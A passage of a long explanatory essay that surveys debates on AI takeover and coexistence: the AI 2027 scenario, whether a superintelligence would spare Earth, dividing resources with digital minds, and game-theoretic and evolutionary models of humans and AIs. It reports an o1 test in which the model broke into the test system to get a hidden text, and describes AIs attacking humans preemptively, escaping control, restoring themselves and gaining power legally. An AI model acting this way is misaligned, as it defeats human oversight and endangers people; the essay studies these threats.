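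Kokotajlo himself worries about this. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he expected about ten superintelligent minds to decide almost everything, and thought that between one and 100 people might choose their values. He would rather let everyone vote on those values, so that the AIs had to respect certain rights for all humans and give each person a share of the profits. He puts the chance of a better future, with international coordination and such a democratic process, at roughly 25 to 30 percent.

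### How seriously to take the scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. For the second ending, they went back to the committee's vote and looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. They don't offer either ending as a plan. They think the committee should vote to slow down, but they don't endorse many of the later decisions, and they admit that the second ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. According to the summary of Rodriguez's interview, Kokotajlo called that ending a "terrifying path". His team later published AI 2040, which is much closer to a recommendation.

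The scenario also overestimated the speed of AI progress in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared its forecasts for that year with what happened, and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The best AI in mid-2025 scored 74.5 percent on a well-known programming test, below the predicted 85 percent. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted for the leading company.

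In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which shifts the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The grade covers only 2025, so later progress could raise or lower it.

A few years' delay doesn't affect the logic of either ending, but a smaller lead might. They had imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and they found that the real lead among the top American companies was more like zero to two months. The committee in the story can slow the leading project with one vote. If several companies were level, all of them would have to slow down at once. The President merges the companies only after the vote, and by then a close competitor might already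 have overtaken OpenBrain.

### Whether a superintelligence would spare the Earth a little sunlight

By 2035 in the race ending, Consensus-1 is taking planets apart and has the whole Sun to itself. It could have left people the Earth and given up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would need to leave only a small gap to let sunlight reach the Earth.

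In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky answers by comparing the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 of the luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune of about $170 billion, which is the same fraction. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he won't send you $77 unless he wants to. Even if he gave $77 each to causes picked at random, his money would run out after about 2 billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that.

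Some people hope that the AI would be content with a modest amount of energy. Yudkowsky thinks AI companies would regard such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He points to a security test of o1, a 2024 OpenAI model, which had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden text. The program failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a way into the system that ran the test, started a new copy of the program and had it print the text. He argues that AI that solves hard problems tends to be this persistent, and that a lazy superintelligence might build a hard-working one to serve it. This is a good reason to expect at least one ambitious AI. But it doesn't show that such an AI would care only about its ambitions, since ambitious people sometimes give money away.

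He concedes that the outcome depends on whether the AI cares about us. If it did, it could keep us alive with a small part of the solar system's resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and others have replied that slight concern for humans might be enough for an AI to spare them. The larger the universe, the smaller the share of it the AI would give up by doing so, and the less it would have to care. Leaving the Earth its sunlight would be the smallest part of that sacrifice. An AI that wants to settle everything within reach would lose much more through delay. At three galaxies a year and 100 billion stars per galaxy, it would lose about 10,000 stars for every second it waited, while the Earth's sunlight is less than a billionth of one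 star's output. But by Ord's figures, an AI willing to give up a billionth of everything it could ever have could wait five years, which would probably be long enough to work around the Earth and use Mercury and the asteroids instead.

The gap in the collectors would also have to follow the Earth around the Sun, and someone would have to maintain it. A permanent gap along the whole orbit would lose about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output, roughly 90,000 times as much as a gap that moves with the Earth. People might also build a second superintelligence, so the AI would have reason to supervise them. All of this would still take only a small share of the AI's resources, but the people on such a reserve would have no real say in anything beyond it, and perhaps not much within it.

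The remaining disagreement is about how likely an AI is to care slightly about humans. In the story Agent-4 doesn't care at all, but Kokotajlo and colleagues say it's quite plausible that a real Agent-4 would care to some extent about people's well-being, rights or preferences. Slight concern is more likely than the comparison with Arnault suggests, because humans aren't a random cause among trillions to an AI that learned from human writing and spent its training trying to please human evaluators. But the AI could easily care about the wrong thing. One with a mild interest in human minds might be satisfied with the scans in the memory bank, and one that wanted human approval might prefer the office creatures. Slight concern would save us only if the AI cared about living people and what they want for themselves.

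The other hope is trade. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky imagines that Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each still gets 30 of both, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Similarly, people might sell something to a superintelligence in return for sunlight.

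But the rule assumes that the Sylvanians stay alive and keep their land. If Freedonia could take the land and use it better, it might gain more that way than from trade. Horses could still pull things after cars arrived, but many no longer earned the cost of their feed. People could keep their sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with the same light. It would be surprising if they could. Law could change the result only if somebody could enforce it against the superintelligence.

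The race ending supports Yudkowsky on this point. The robot economy trades with people while it is small and stops needing them once it can make everything itself. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 gets its stars because it can still do damage when it makes its offer. People have that kind of power in the race ending too, until about the end of 2027, because Agent-5 is still afraid that they will switch it off. They could have demanded a share of space then, along with a way to enforce it that they could check themselves. But they don't ask for anything, because they believe Agent-5 is already on their side.

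## Shulman and Bostrom on dividing resources between humans and digital minds

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what people should do about machines that deserve a share of resources, perhaps a much larger one than ours, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020 draft, published as a book chapter in 2021). In AI 2027, by contrast, DeepCent-2 gets its stars by bargaining from strength. Shulman and Bostrom would let digital minds have nearly everything and keep a tiny part for humans. They think both sides could do very well, because even a tiny part of the reachable universe is enormous.

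### Why a digital mind might benefit more than a person

A *super-beneficiary* is a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than a human does. Shulman and Bostrom first called such a being a "utility monster", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term, but later dropped the name as potentially offensive. They list nine ways digital minds could outdo humans, four of which matter most for dividing resources.

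Software is easy to copy. A baby takes nine months to arrive and many years to grow up, while a computer could start a copy of an adult mind almost at once. If each copy earned enough to pay for another computer, the population could keep doubling until it ran short of energy or material. Many of these lives might be very short. Companies replace old software when a better version comes out, and doing the same to digital minds would mean deleting huge numbers that could have lived for centuries. People usually think dying young is a great loss, so these minds might have an especially strong claim to whatever they needed to live longer.

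Digital minds may also cost little to maintain, since they don't need houses, doctors or clean air. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy for one month of a human life could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers complains that they give hardly any evidence for such low upkeep costs. Present hardware uses far more energy than their example allows. On Arbital's figure for the brain, one mind would need about 100 of today's best graphics cards for home computers, drawing roughly 60 kilowatts in total. Humanity uses about 1.5 kilowatts per person. Computers would have to become 40 times more efficient to match that, and 4,800 times more efficient to fit the example. Chip efficiency has improved by more than that since the 1980s, so low upkeep costs are a plausible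 forecast, but present hardware hasn't achieved them.

Speed is another advantage of digital minds. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind could run at least thousands of times faster than ours. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through 80 years in 29 days. It would also need roughly a thousand times the hardware, so one fast mind is no more efficient than a thousand slow ones. But unlike a human, a digital mind could spend extra money on hardware to experience more life in the same time, almost without limit.

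Finally, digital minds might enjoy themselves more than humans do. Humans get full, bored and used to things, but designers could leave those limits out. They might even create pleasures beyond any human's. Evolution had more reason to make pain intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could make pleasure as strong as pain.

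Mathers has doubts about both claims. A mind that never tired of anything might repeat one pleasure forever, which would be a very good life only if pleasure is all that matters. He also suspects that the strongest possible pleasure is equally strong in every conscious mind, because it's hard to say what would make one individual's pleasure more intense than another's. A reader replied that designers could copy a human brain and intensify the copy's experiences step by step, which would make at least the original and the copy comparable. Mathers conceded that his own way of putting minds on a common scale probably doesn't work as it stands.

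The other routes depend more on what makes a life go well. If it is having your wishes come true, designers could build minds whose only wish is already met, such as that there be at least fourteen stars. If it is friendship, knowledge and virtue, a digital mind might have more of each. The size of a mind could matter too, since it would be a strange coincidence if the human brain were the best size for turning resources into well-being.

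Mathers's best objection is that Shulman and Bostrom confuse numbers with efficiency. A billion copies of a digital mind may have more total well-being than one person, but that doesn't show that they get more well-being from each unit of energy. Copying determines how soon digital minds outnumber us, while efficiency depends on how much energy each mind needs and how much pleasure it feels.

The number of digital minds will probably cause trouble before any individual mind's capacity for well-being does. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts, whose median estimate of the chance of conscious computer systems by 2050 was 50 percent. Assuming that the first one arrived by 2040, the median expectation was that digital minds would match the total capacity for well-being of a billion humans within five years. But most doubted that minds with over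 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much to that total in the first decade. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

### What equal treatment would do to humans

A strict utilitarian would give super-beneficiaries all resources, even if humans died out as a result. Most people aren't strict utilitarians, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that ordinary ideas of fairness lead to a similar problem.

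If taxes raised $80 trillion a year for a basic income, like the pensions in Moravec's plan, 8 billion people would get $10,000 each. If 8 trillion digital minds joined them and everyone got the same amount, the payment would fall to about $10. A digital mind that costs $5 a year to run could live on that, but a human would starve. Paying out the money where it does the most good would be even worse for humans, because the sum that keeps a human alive for another day might run a digital mind for another year.

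Mathers replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few call this unfair, so a government could pay humans more because they need more. He is right about the principle, but unequal payments would save humans only if someone also limited copying. In the example, paying humans $2,000 and digital minds $5 would leave enough for 12.8 trillion digital minds. If their population doubled every month, it would grow from 8 trillion to that number in about three weeks.

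People could insist that humans come first. States already treat their own citizens better than foreigners who are poorer and just as deserving. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people once used similar arguments to defend the oppression of other humans, and ask whether putting humans first would be any better than a doctrine of racial supremacy. A gentler version of the argument is that we owe more to those who share our lives. But that would include a digital assistant who had worked with a family for years, and the family might then owe it more than they owe a human stranger on the other side of the world.

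### The cost of not creating them

The obvious way for humans to avoid having to give anything up for super-beneficiaries is never to create them. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued along these lines against creating "posthumans" with stronger claims than ours.

Whether leaving out digital minds wrongs anyone depends on a dispute about creating people. On one view, morality requires us to make people happy but doesn't require us to create more happy people, so nobody loses anything if the digital minds never exist. On another, good new lives make the world better, and leaving them out would waste almost all the good the universe could have held. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict version of the first view because it gives us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. Mathers answers that someone can consistently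 want to spare future people harm without thinking it good to create more of them. That seems right, so the climate example doesn't settle the dispute.

Shulman and Bostrom rely more on uncertainty. Someone unsure which view is correct has some reason both to create happy digital minds and to set resources aside for people who already exist. They add that it matters to avoid creating very miserable digital minds, even on many views that see no value in creating happy ones.

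Refusing to create digital minds would also deprive living people of the wealth that digital workers could produce, and a ban on all digital minds would stop anyone from uploading. The ban would have to hold in every country and, eventually, wherever there were computers in space. A temporary ban is easier to defend. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed had mixed views about a moratorium until 2040, leaning slightly in favour. Some thought it would give people time to prepare, while others feared that digital minds would then arrive when more was at stake.

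### Giving humans one part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all resources between humans and digital minds. The table applies them to Arbital's figure of 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars and today's population of 8 billion people.

| Division | Stars for each person | Value to a total utilitarian | Value to an ordinary person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: everything to humans | 50 billion | tiny | 100% |
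| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | none | 100% | none, if humans die out |
| C: 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | 5 million | about 99.99% | perhaps 90% or more |

The human share in C is 4 × 10¹⁶ stars, or about 160,000 times as many as there are in the Milky Way.

For a utilitarian, if twice as many stars can support twice as many happy minds, giving humans 0.01 percent of the stars loses 0.01 percent of the value. The loss is still huge in absolute terms. At Arbital's minimum of 10²⁵ minds per star, the human share could have supported 4 × 10⁴¹ digital minds at once.

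The 90 percent is harder to check because Shulman and Bostrom don't derive it. Mathers assumes they mean that extra wealth matters less and less to people who are already rich. A common way to model this is to assume that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of well-being. If we count from today's 1.5 kilowatts per person and treat every star as being as bright as the Sun, division A gives each person about 34 tenfold increases and C gives about 30. That makes C roughly 88 percent as good as A, close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

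But some human wishes don't level off like this. Someone who wants as many descendants as possible, or a temple around every star, would find C only 0.01 percent as good as A. Mathers notes that Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" suggested that future humans might find new ways to be very happy that take a lot of resources. C could still be better for humans than a world without digital minds. If those minds made the economy more than 10,000 times larger, 0.01 percent of it would be more than the whole economy without them. Even 0.01 percent of the Sun's output is over 3 billion times the power that humanity uses now.

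On the table's figures, someone who cares only about humans should prefer the bargain, C, to a gamble between A and B unless the chance of A is above 90 percent. A total utilitarian should prefer C unless the chance of B is above 99.99 percent. So both should accept the bargain while the outcome is in real doubt. But once the digital minds are certain to win, any strict utilitarians among them would have no reason of their own to leave us 4 × 10¹⁶ stars.

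A 0.01 percent share is only one possibility. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest several minimum shares, and say that the case is weaker for larger ones. The least demanding is that everybody should have a fantastically good life. The next is one quadrillionth of all resources for each person, or 400,000 stars. The most generous gives existing humans perhaps 10 percent between them, or 5 billion stars each. Bostrom and Shulman also think past generations might deserve more than 1 percent of humanity's allocation, which could be used, for instance, to carry out their wishes.

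Dividing resources by distance from Earth could make the bargain easier. Bostrom and Shulman observe that total utilitarians don't care where or when good lives occur, so their share could mostly lie in remote galaxies. Le Noac'h adds in *Super-beneficiaries* that how anyone uses distant galaxies may not matter much on moral views based on duties and rights. If humans took the nearest 0.01 percent of the volume within reach of the fastest probes, their region would extend about 600 million light-years from Earth. That is well inside Ord's limit for a return trip, so people could still send messages across it and get replies.

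### When voters can copy themselves

Digital minds with equal rights would also outvote humans. That might be fair if they were just a large population with its own interests. The more serious problem is that anyone with enough computers could produce voters. In a country with 150 million voters, a candidate could win by making 151 million copies of one loyal supporter the day before an election. *Ideas wanted*, a request for suggestions published by the institute where Shulman and Bostrom worked, raised this problem for uploads and asked whether democracy could survive it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that if every running AI had one vote, the digital beings that copied themselves fastest would gain most of the power.

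Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. If a woman uploaded herself and made nine copies of the upload, each of the ten uploads would have a tenth of a vote. This would remove the incentive to copy for votes, but a newly designed digital mind has no original whose vote it could share. If such minds never got votes, they would be a permanent underclass, but if each got a full vote, companies could design voters to order. Another idea is to give less weight to voters who closely resemble each other. A campaign could get around that by giving its copies different hobbies but the same politics.

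The remaining option is to limit how many new minds anyone may create. To test whether this would be unfair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely restrict that, perhaps by setting quotas or by making parents put up enough money in advance to support each child. If such limits would be fair for humans with these machines, they are probably fair for digital minds too.

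But enforcing a rule on every computer would require inspectors in every computer. Bostrom and Shulman propose digital inspectors that search a private machine, report any crime and then erase their memory of everything else. People might accept this on Earth, but it would be much harder to keep up across 4 billion galaxies.

Even a perfectly enforced limit on copying would keep humans in the majority only if it held the digital population below ours forever. That would be hard to defend if digital minds mattered as much as we do. A constitution could instead let humans veto changes to their share of resources, but give them no other special power. This would be a much smaller privilege than a permanent majority, though it would protect people only if someone enforced it.

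### Whether a share lasts without power

Shulman and Bostrom compare humans in this future to other minorities whose upkeep is expensive, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison to rhinos isn't very reassuring, because only two northern white rhinos are left. The royal family has kept its palaces for centuries after losing most of its power, but it depends on a Parliament that makes decisions at human speed, and digital minds could make them much faster.

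Digital politics could move much faster than human politics. Bostrom and Shulman note that if revolutions and seizures of property came as often as they have in history, but on a digital timescale, a person would have to live through an implausible number of them. If digital minds ran a thousand times faster than humans and had one upheaval in every hundred of their years, an 80-year human life would include 800 upheavals. If each had only a 1 percent chance of taking away humans' share, the chance of keeping it for life would be about 1 in 3,000. Protecting the share would therefore require institutions far more stable than any that exist now, which is close to requiring a lock-in.

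Bostrom and Shulman also warn that whoever can use unclaimed resources in space could soon outgrow everyone else, much as Moravec's forecast suggested. Humans who owned millions of stars only on paper would fall behind if digital minds built the ships.

Shulman and Bostrom's main suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to protect the arrangement and will design their successors to want the same. This raises the question of whether it is wrong to build someone who will agree with you. Many people would object to parents who edited an embryo's genes to make their child obedient. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave their child's to nature. They also hope designers could avoid the inner conflict that such a child might suffer.

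The suggestion is in some tension with their later advice in the *Propositions* that consent doesn't reliably protect an AI when somebody has engineered that consent. A digital mind's support for the human share would be engineered in this way, so it can't show that the arrangement is fair. The arrangement might still be fair if the minds live well and give up only 0.01 percent.

The proposal also has a practical difficulty, since reliably building minds that protect humans, and whose successors do too, would require largely solving the alignment problem. Zack M. Davis makes this point in *Comment on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. He notes that the arithmetic works even without super-beneficiaries. An AI that only wanted paperclips could take 99.99 percent of the universe and leave us the rest, which would satisfy both sides almost completely. But we lack a way to make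 that deal and know that the AI will keep it.

Davis also doubts that human ideas of fair exchange will carry over to machines, because people learned to cooperate with others of roughly equal strength. One of the two authors replied in the comments that the list was what remained of an abandoned book. He agreed that analogies probably work poorly here, but thought that reasoning from first principles might go wrong just as often, so he wanted to use both. His reply is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't address Davis's point about the deal.

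### If nobody knows who counts, or if humans multiply

As the example with 100 galaxies showed, leaving humans a small share is a good hedge when people can't tell whether machines have moral status. It is harder to decide which machines should get the other 99.99 percent. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that it is easier to tell which systems look like moral patients than which are. The share for digital minds could therefore go to the systems that most convincingly appear to suffer or feel joy. Philosophers also disagree about the right test. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that an AI agent could have a life that goes well or badly without being conscious. Most of Caviola and Saad's experts doubted this. *Artificial Persons* (2026) proposes asking whether an AI is a person instead of waiting for agreement about sentience, and says that personhood would have direct political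 implications.

Which test we choose affects what humans stand to lose. If well-being counts, super-beneficiaries have a strong claim to our resources. If personhood counts, they may have no better claim to a galaxy than anyone else, however much they would enjoy it, but their claim to a vote is much stronger. An agreement that only divided up the stars would then leave out the vote, which is what they are owed most.

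Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early, so people could decide the human share first and leave the rest open. But the human share has to be permanent to be worth much, and the rest can stay open only if nobody takes it in the meantime.

Human population growth is a smaller problem than it looks, because travel time would limit people before the size of their share did. At 1 percent growth a year, 5 million stars per person would shrink to one star each in about 1,550 years. But even at the speed of light, ships could have reached only tens of millions of stars by then. Roughly a billion people would be living around each of those stars, with nearly all of humanity's share still untouched, so a larger share wouldn't help.

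If uploads count as human, they could fill the human share much faster, because one person could copy herself until she had more descendants than everyone else combined. One remedy is to give each person alive on a certain date a fixed estate, which they would have to divide with their copies or children. This would protect everyone else's share if someone made a trillion copies, but the copies would be born poor through no fault of their own.

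### Losing control by granting rights

Humans might also lose control even if no one breaks a bargain or attacks them. Suppose customers find digital companions fake when they only want to please. A company then builds companions with ambitions of their own, who object to being switched off. People grow fond of them and campaign for their freedom, or a court rules that existing laws protect them. The companions earn wages, buy companies and eventually vote. After some decades, they have come to run most of the economy and the government entirely by legal means.

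These minds could be dangerous to humans even if they had human values. A digital politician with an ordinary human conscience might see that the money spent keeping one elderly person alive could give a thousand digital minds another year, and regretfully cut the person's benefits. Human governments make similar choices about expensive medicines.

One response is to build only minds that are content to serve. Such minds might never ask for power, but some people think that creating happy servants is wrong in itself, like breeding humans to enjoy slavery. Another is to let digital minds govern themselves elsewhere while only humans vote on Earth. This partition would have the same weakness as Moravec's.

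Governments could also grant rights in stages, starting with protection from cruelty and leaving votes until later. The public may prefer this approach. The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed expected moderate public support for basic protections within a decade of the first digital mind, but only limited support for full civil rights. Withholding rights is also risky, because digital minds with no lawful way to get what they want have more reason to take it by force.

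Bostrom and Shulman would reduce that danger by compensating AIs for the restrictions. They suggest that people owe something to AIs they confine for public safety, even misaligned ones, and could save copies of these AIs and compensate them once it was safe. Davis likes the idea but wonders whether he is being naive, since an AI that won might not save copies of us. Even giving away a whole galaxy would use only a tiny part of the resources within reach. But a confined AI would have to believe that humans would keep their word and still own a galaxy when the time came to give it.

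## Two formal models of humans and AIs living side by side

A deal between humans and AIs is safer if each side gains by keeping it. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* works out when an AI would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) works out when AIs that help people would outnumber AIs that don't. Both models describe people and AIs living within easy reach of each other, and neither requires AIs to care about people at all.

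### Why each side would strike first

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, built their 2024 model around moderately powerful AIs. These AIs have goals that conflict with ours, can predict what people will do, and might escape human control, but they would still lose something in a war. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. People attack by switching the AIs off, retraining them or taking full control of them. AIs attack by permanently removing people from power, for example with engineered diseases or drones. The table gives the payoffs in arbitrary units.

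| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people and AIs stay at peace, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacks reduce the total because weapons and damage use up resources. Even so, each side gets more by attacking, whether or not the other does. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

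Laws against harming people wouldn't change this by themselves, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

People could promise not to switch off, delete or reprogram AIs needlessly, while still making them work. Salib and Goldstein suppose that under this rule an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and people get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, so it obeys. But this peace lasts only while people exploit the AI. If they left it alone instead, it could get 5,000 by attacking them, compared with 3,000 by keeping the peace.

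The AI would also have good reason to doubt the promise, because everything the right gives AIs is taken from what people have. If people expected AIs to grow stronger every year, they would be tempted to break the promise while they still could.

For some payoffs, no version of the right works. The AI must get more than 1,000 to prefer obeying, and people must keep more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting the AI over ignoring it, so the total to divide must be more than 4,000. If a one-sided attack left 3,999 instead of 5,000, the total would be too small.

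### How trade could pay better than war

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs three rights that companies already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue anyone who damages them. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a breach. But courts could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design.

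In the paper's example, each side gets a payoff of 1 without a deal and 3 if both sides deliver. Without courts, a side that takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the victim gets nothing, so nobody trades. With courts, the cheat has to pay damages and ends up with 2, so both sides do better by delivering. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue means people can't get a better price by threatening to delete it.

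A war happens once, while deals can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack. The AI now also has something to lose, so fines can deter it from smaller crimes.

However, this makes peace possible but not certain, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If an AI expects exactly 1,667 deals, trade beats a surprise attack by 1 point, but waiting peacefully while people attack leaves it 1,000 points worse off than attacking. It will then strike first if it thinks there is even about a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will attack. If it expects 2,000 deals, it should trade unless it thinks an attack is more likely than not. So peace requires both sides to expect a long future of trade and not to be too afraid that the other will attack.

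They also need patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out people's usual tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals are needed, which is too optimistic. If each deal counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3 divided by 0.001, or 3,000, and no number of deals will beat a surprise attack. The discount has to stay below 0.06 percent per deal for peace to hold. Parties that trade every day could discount the future by about 20 percent a year and still keep the peace, but parties that trade once a decade would have to be extraordinarily patient.

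The model also fixes the gain from a surprise attack at 5,000, but an attacker who waited could seize whatever trade had produced in the meantime. The AIs in the race ending of AI 2027 do roughly this.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely among humans. In Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other, there is less conflict between them. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But those groups were much closer in strength than people and a superintelligence would be.

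Because war destroys resources, both sides can gain from a deal even when one is much stronger. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40 percent from fighting and should accept any deal that offers more. Suppose instead that AIs would win with 99 percent probability and that the war would destroy only 1 percent. They could expect 98 percent from fighting, so people could get at most 2 percent from a deal. That is still 200 times the share that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. But the most people could get shrinks to nothing as the AIs become certain to win and the war destroys less and less. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose would make no difference to an AI that strong.

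### When work no longer pays for food

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to sell. They can sell land and minerals only once, but they might be able to sell their labour for longer, even after AIs are better at every job. The reason is comparative advantage, the rule behind Yudkowsky's example with hot dogs and buns. Salib and Goldstein illustrate it with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it.

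An AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible might hire people for the same reason. It could maintain its servers with robots, but the chips that steered them would be unavailable for finding primes. Hiring a person might cost less, even if the person worked more slowly. The smarter the AI, the more each chip-hour is worth to it, so improvement in machines doesn't by itself defeat the argument.

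It stops working if people use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't use up computer chips, so an AI that is short of chips can keep human workers without losing any. But if it is short of energy, every worker competes with it for energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that such an AI would rather take the power stations and let people starve. They suggest that a more powerful AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, after which it would be short of chips again. That might work for a while, but an AI with plenty of energy can make more chips, and it will eventually want the energy to run them.

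Even voluntary trade may not keep people alive. In an invented example, a worker does ten repairs a day, each of which saves an AI one hour of chip time. Then AIs find better uses for their chips and start bidding for more land and energy.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ten chip-hours to the AI | $30 | $60 |
| Worker's pay | $20 | $40 |
| AI's gain from the trade | $10 | $20 |
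| Worker's cost of food, housing and energy | $15 | $80 |
| What the worker has left | $5 | −$40 |

Both still benefit from the trade, since the AI gains twice as much as before and the worker is better off with $40 than with nothing. But the worker can't live on $40. Harder bargaining wouldn't help, because the AI would do the repairs itself if they cost more than $60. Prices could move like this because a hectare of farmland feeds a few people, while solar panels on it could power roughly 100 of today's top AI chips.

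Salib and Goldstein think people could become very rich, because an AI might pay for their work with scientific discoveries. A worker paid this way would benefit from a cheaper way to grow food, but couldn't pay rent with a vaccine formula.

A landowner would grow rich from the same bidding that ruins the worker. Ownership therefore protects people much more than comparative advantage does, provided the AIs respect property rights. People who own nothing would need a share of the rents, through something like Moravec's pensions.

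### AIs under natural selection

In Salib and Goldstein's model, AIs choose whatever benefits them most. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, who study finance at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a model that works even if AIs make no choices. Companies make more copies of some AIs than others, so any behaviour that leads to more copies will spread.

Lo and Zhao count AIs in "instances", each of which uses a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that inherit the same behaviour form a lineage, such as a family of models from one company. In each generation, which lasts between three months and a year, an instance either does something useful for people or uses everything it has to make more copies. Now and then a shock, such as a software fault or a power failure, hits all instances at once. An instance then survives only if somebody restores it, and people try to restore the helpful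 ones.

The results depend on five quantities:

- *f* is the share of a lineage's instances that help people.
- *p* is the chance of a shock in any AI generation.
- *c* is the cost of helping, as a share of the copies an instance could otherwise have made.
- *s* is the chance that people restore an instance that helped them. They restore an instance that didn't with a chance of 1 − s.
- *a* is the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of people's ability to restore them.

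Lo and Zhao used ChatGPT and Claude to derive some of their results, so it's useful that readers can check the main one by hand. Take the simplest case, where people make no mistakes (s = 1) and AIs can't restore themselves (a = 0). After a shock, the surviving part of a lineage is proportional to f. In a normal generation, the lineage grows in proportion to 1 − cf. Growth multiplies over time, so the lineage that wins in the long run has the highest average logarithm of growth:

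p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − cf) + a constant.

This is highest where p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which gives f = p/c. If shocks hit 2 percent of generations and instances that help people reproduce 10 percent less, selection favours a lineage in which 20 percent of instances help. A lineage with no helpers would vanish at the first shock, and one with only helpers would grow too slowly between shocks.

When people make mistakes or AIs can restore themselves, the favoured share is lower:

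f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

or zero if this is negative. If people judge correctly 95 percent of the time, the share in the example falls from 20 percent to about 15. If the AIs can also restore themselves a tenth as well as people can, it falls to 4 percent. Once they can do it about a fifth as well, nobody helps people even if people never make a mistake.

That can happen without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of AI instances, and the AIs' own ability to restore instances starts at 1 percent of people's. If the AI population grows about twentyfold, each instance can expect so little help from people that helping them is no longer worthwhile.

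People could do better by rewarding helpful AIs all the time. With 95 percent accuracy, a reward of about 11 percent of an instance's normal earnings would more than cover the cost of helping, and selection would then favour lineages in which every instance helps. This supports Salib and Goldstein's case for trade, as long as people can identify the helpful AIs and can still afford to pay them.

### Why the favoured level may be too low for people

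Lo and Zhao assume that people would multiply at some rate without AI, that helpful AIs raise this rate, and that the others lower it. The human growth rate is then

own growth + w × (f × benefit − (1 − f) × harm),

where w is the weight of AI in people's lives. It increases as AIs become more numerous relative to people, up to some maximum. Setting the growth rate to zero at that maximum gives the smallest share of helpers that people can survive with:

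required f = (harm − own growth/maximum w)/(benefit + harm).

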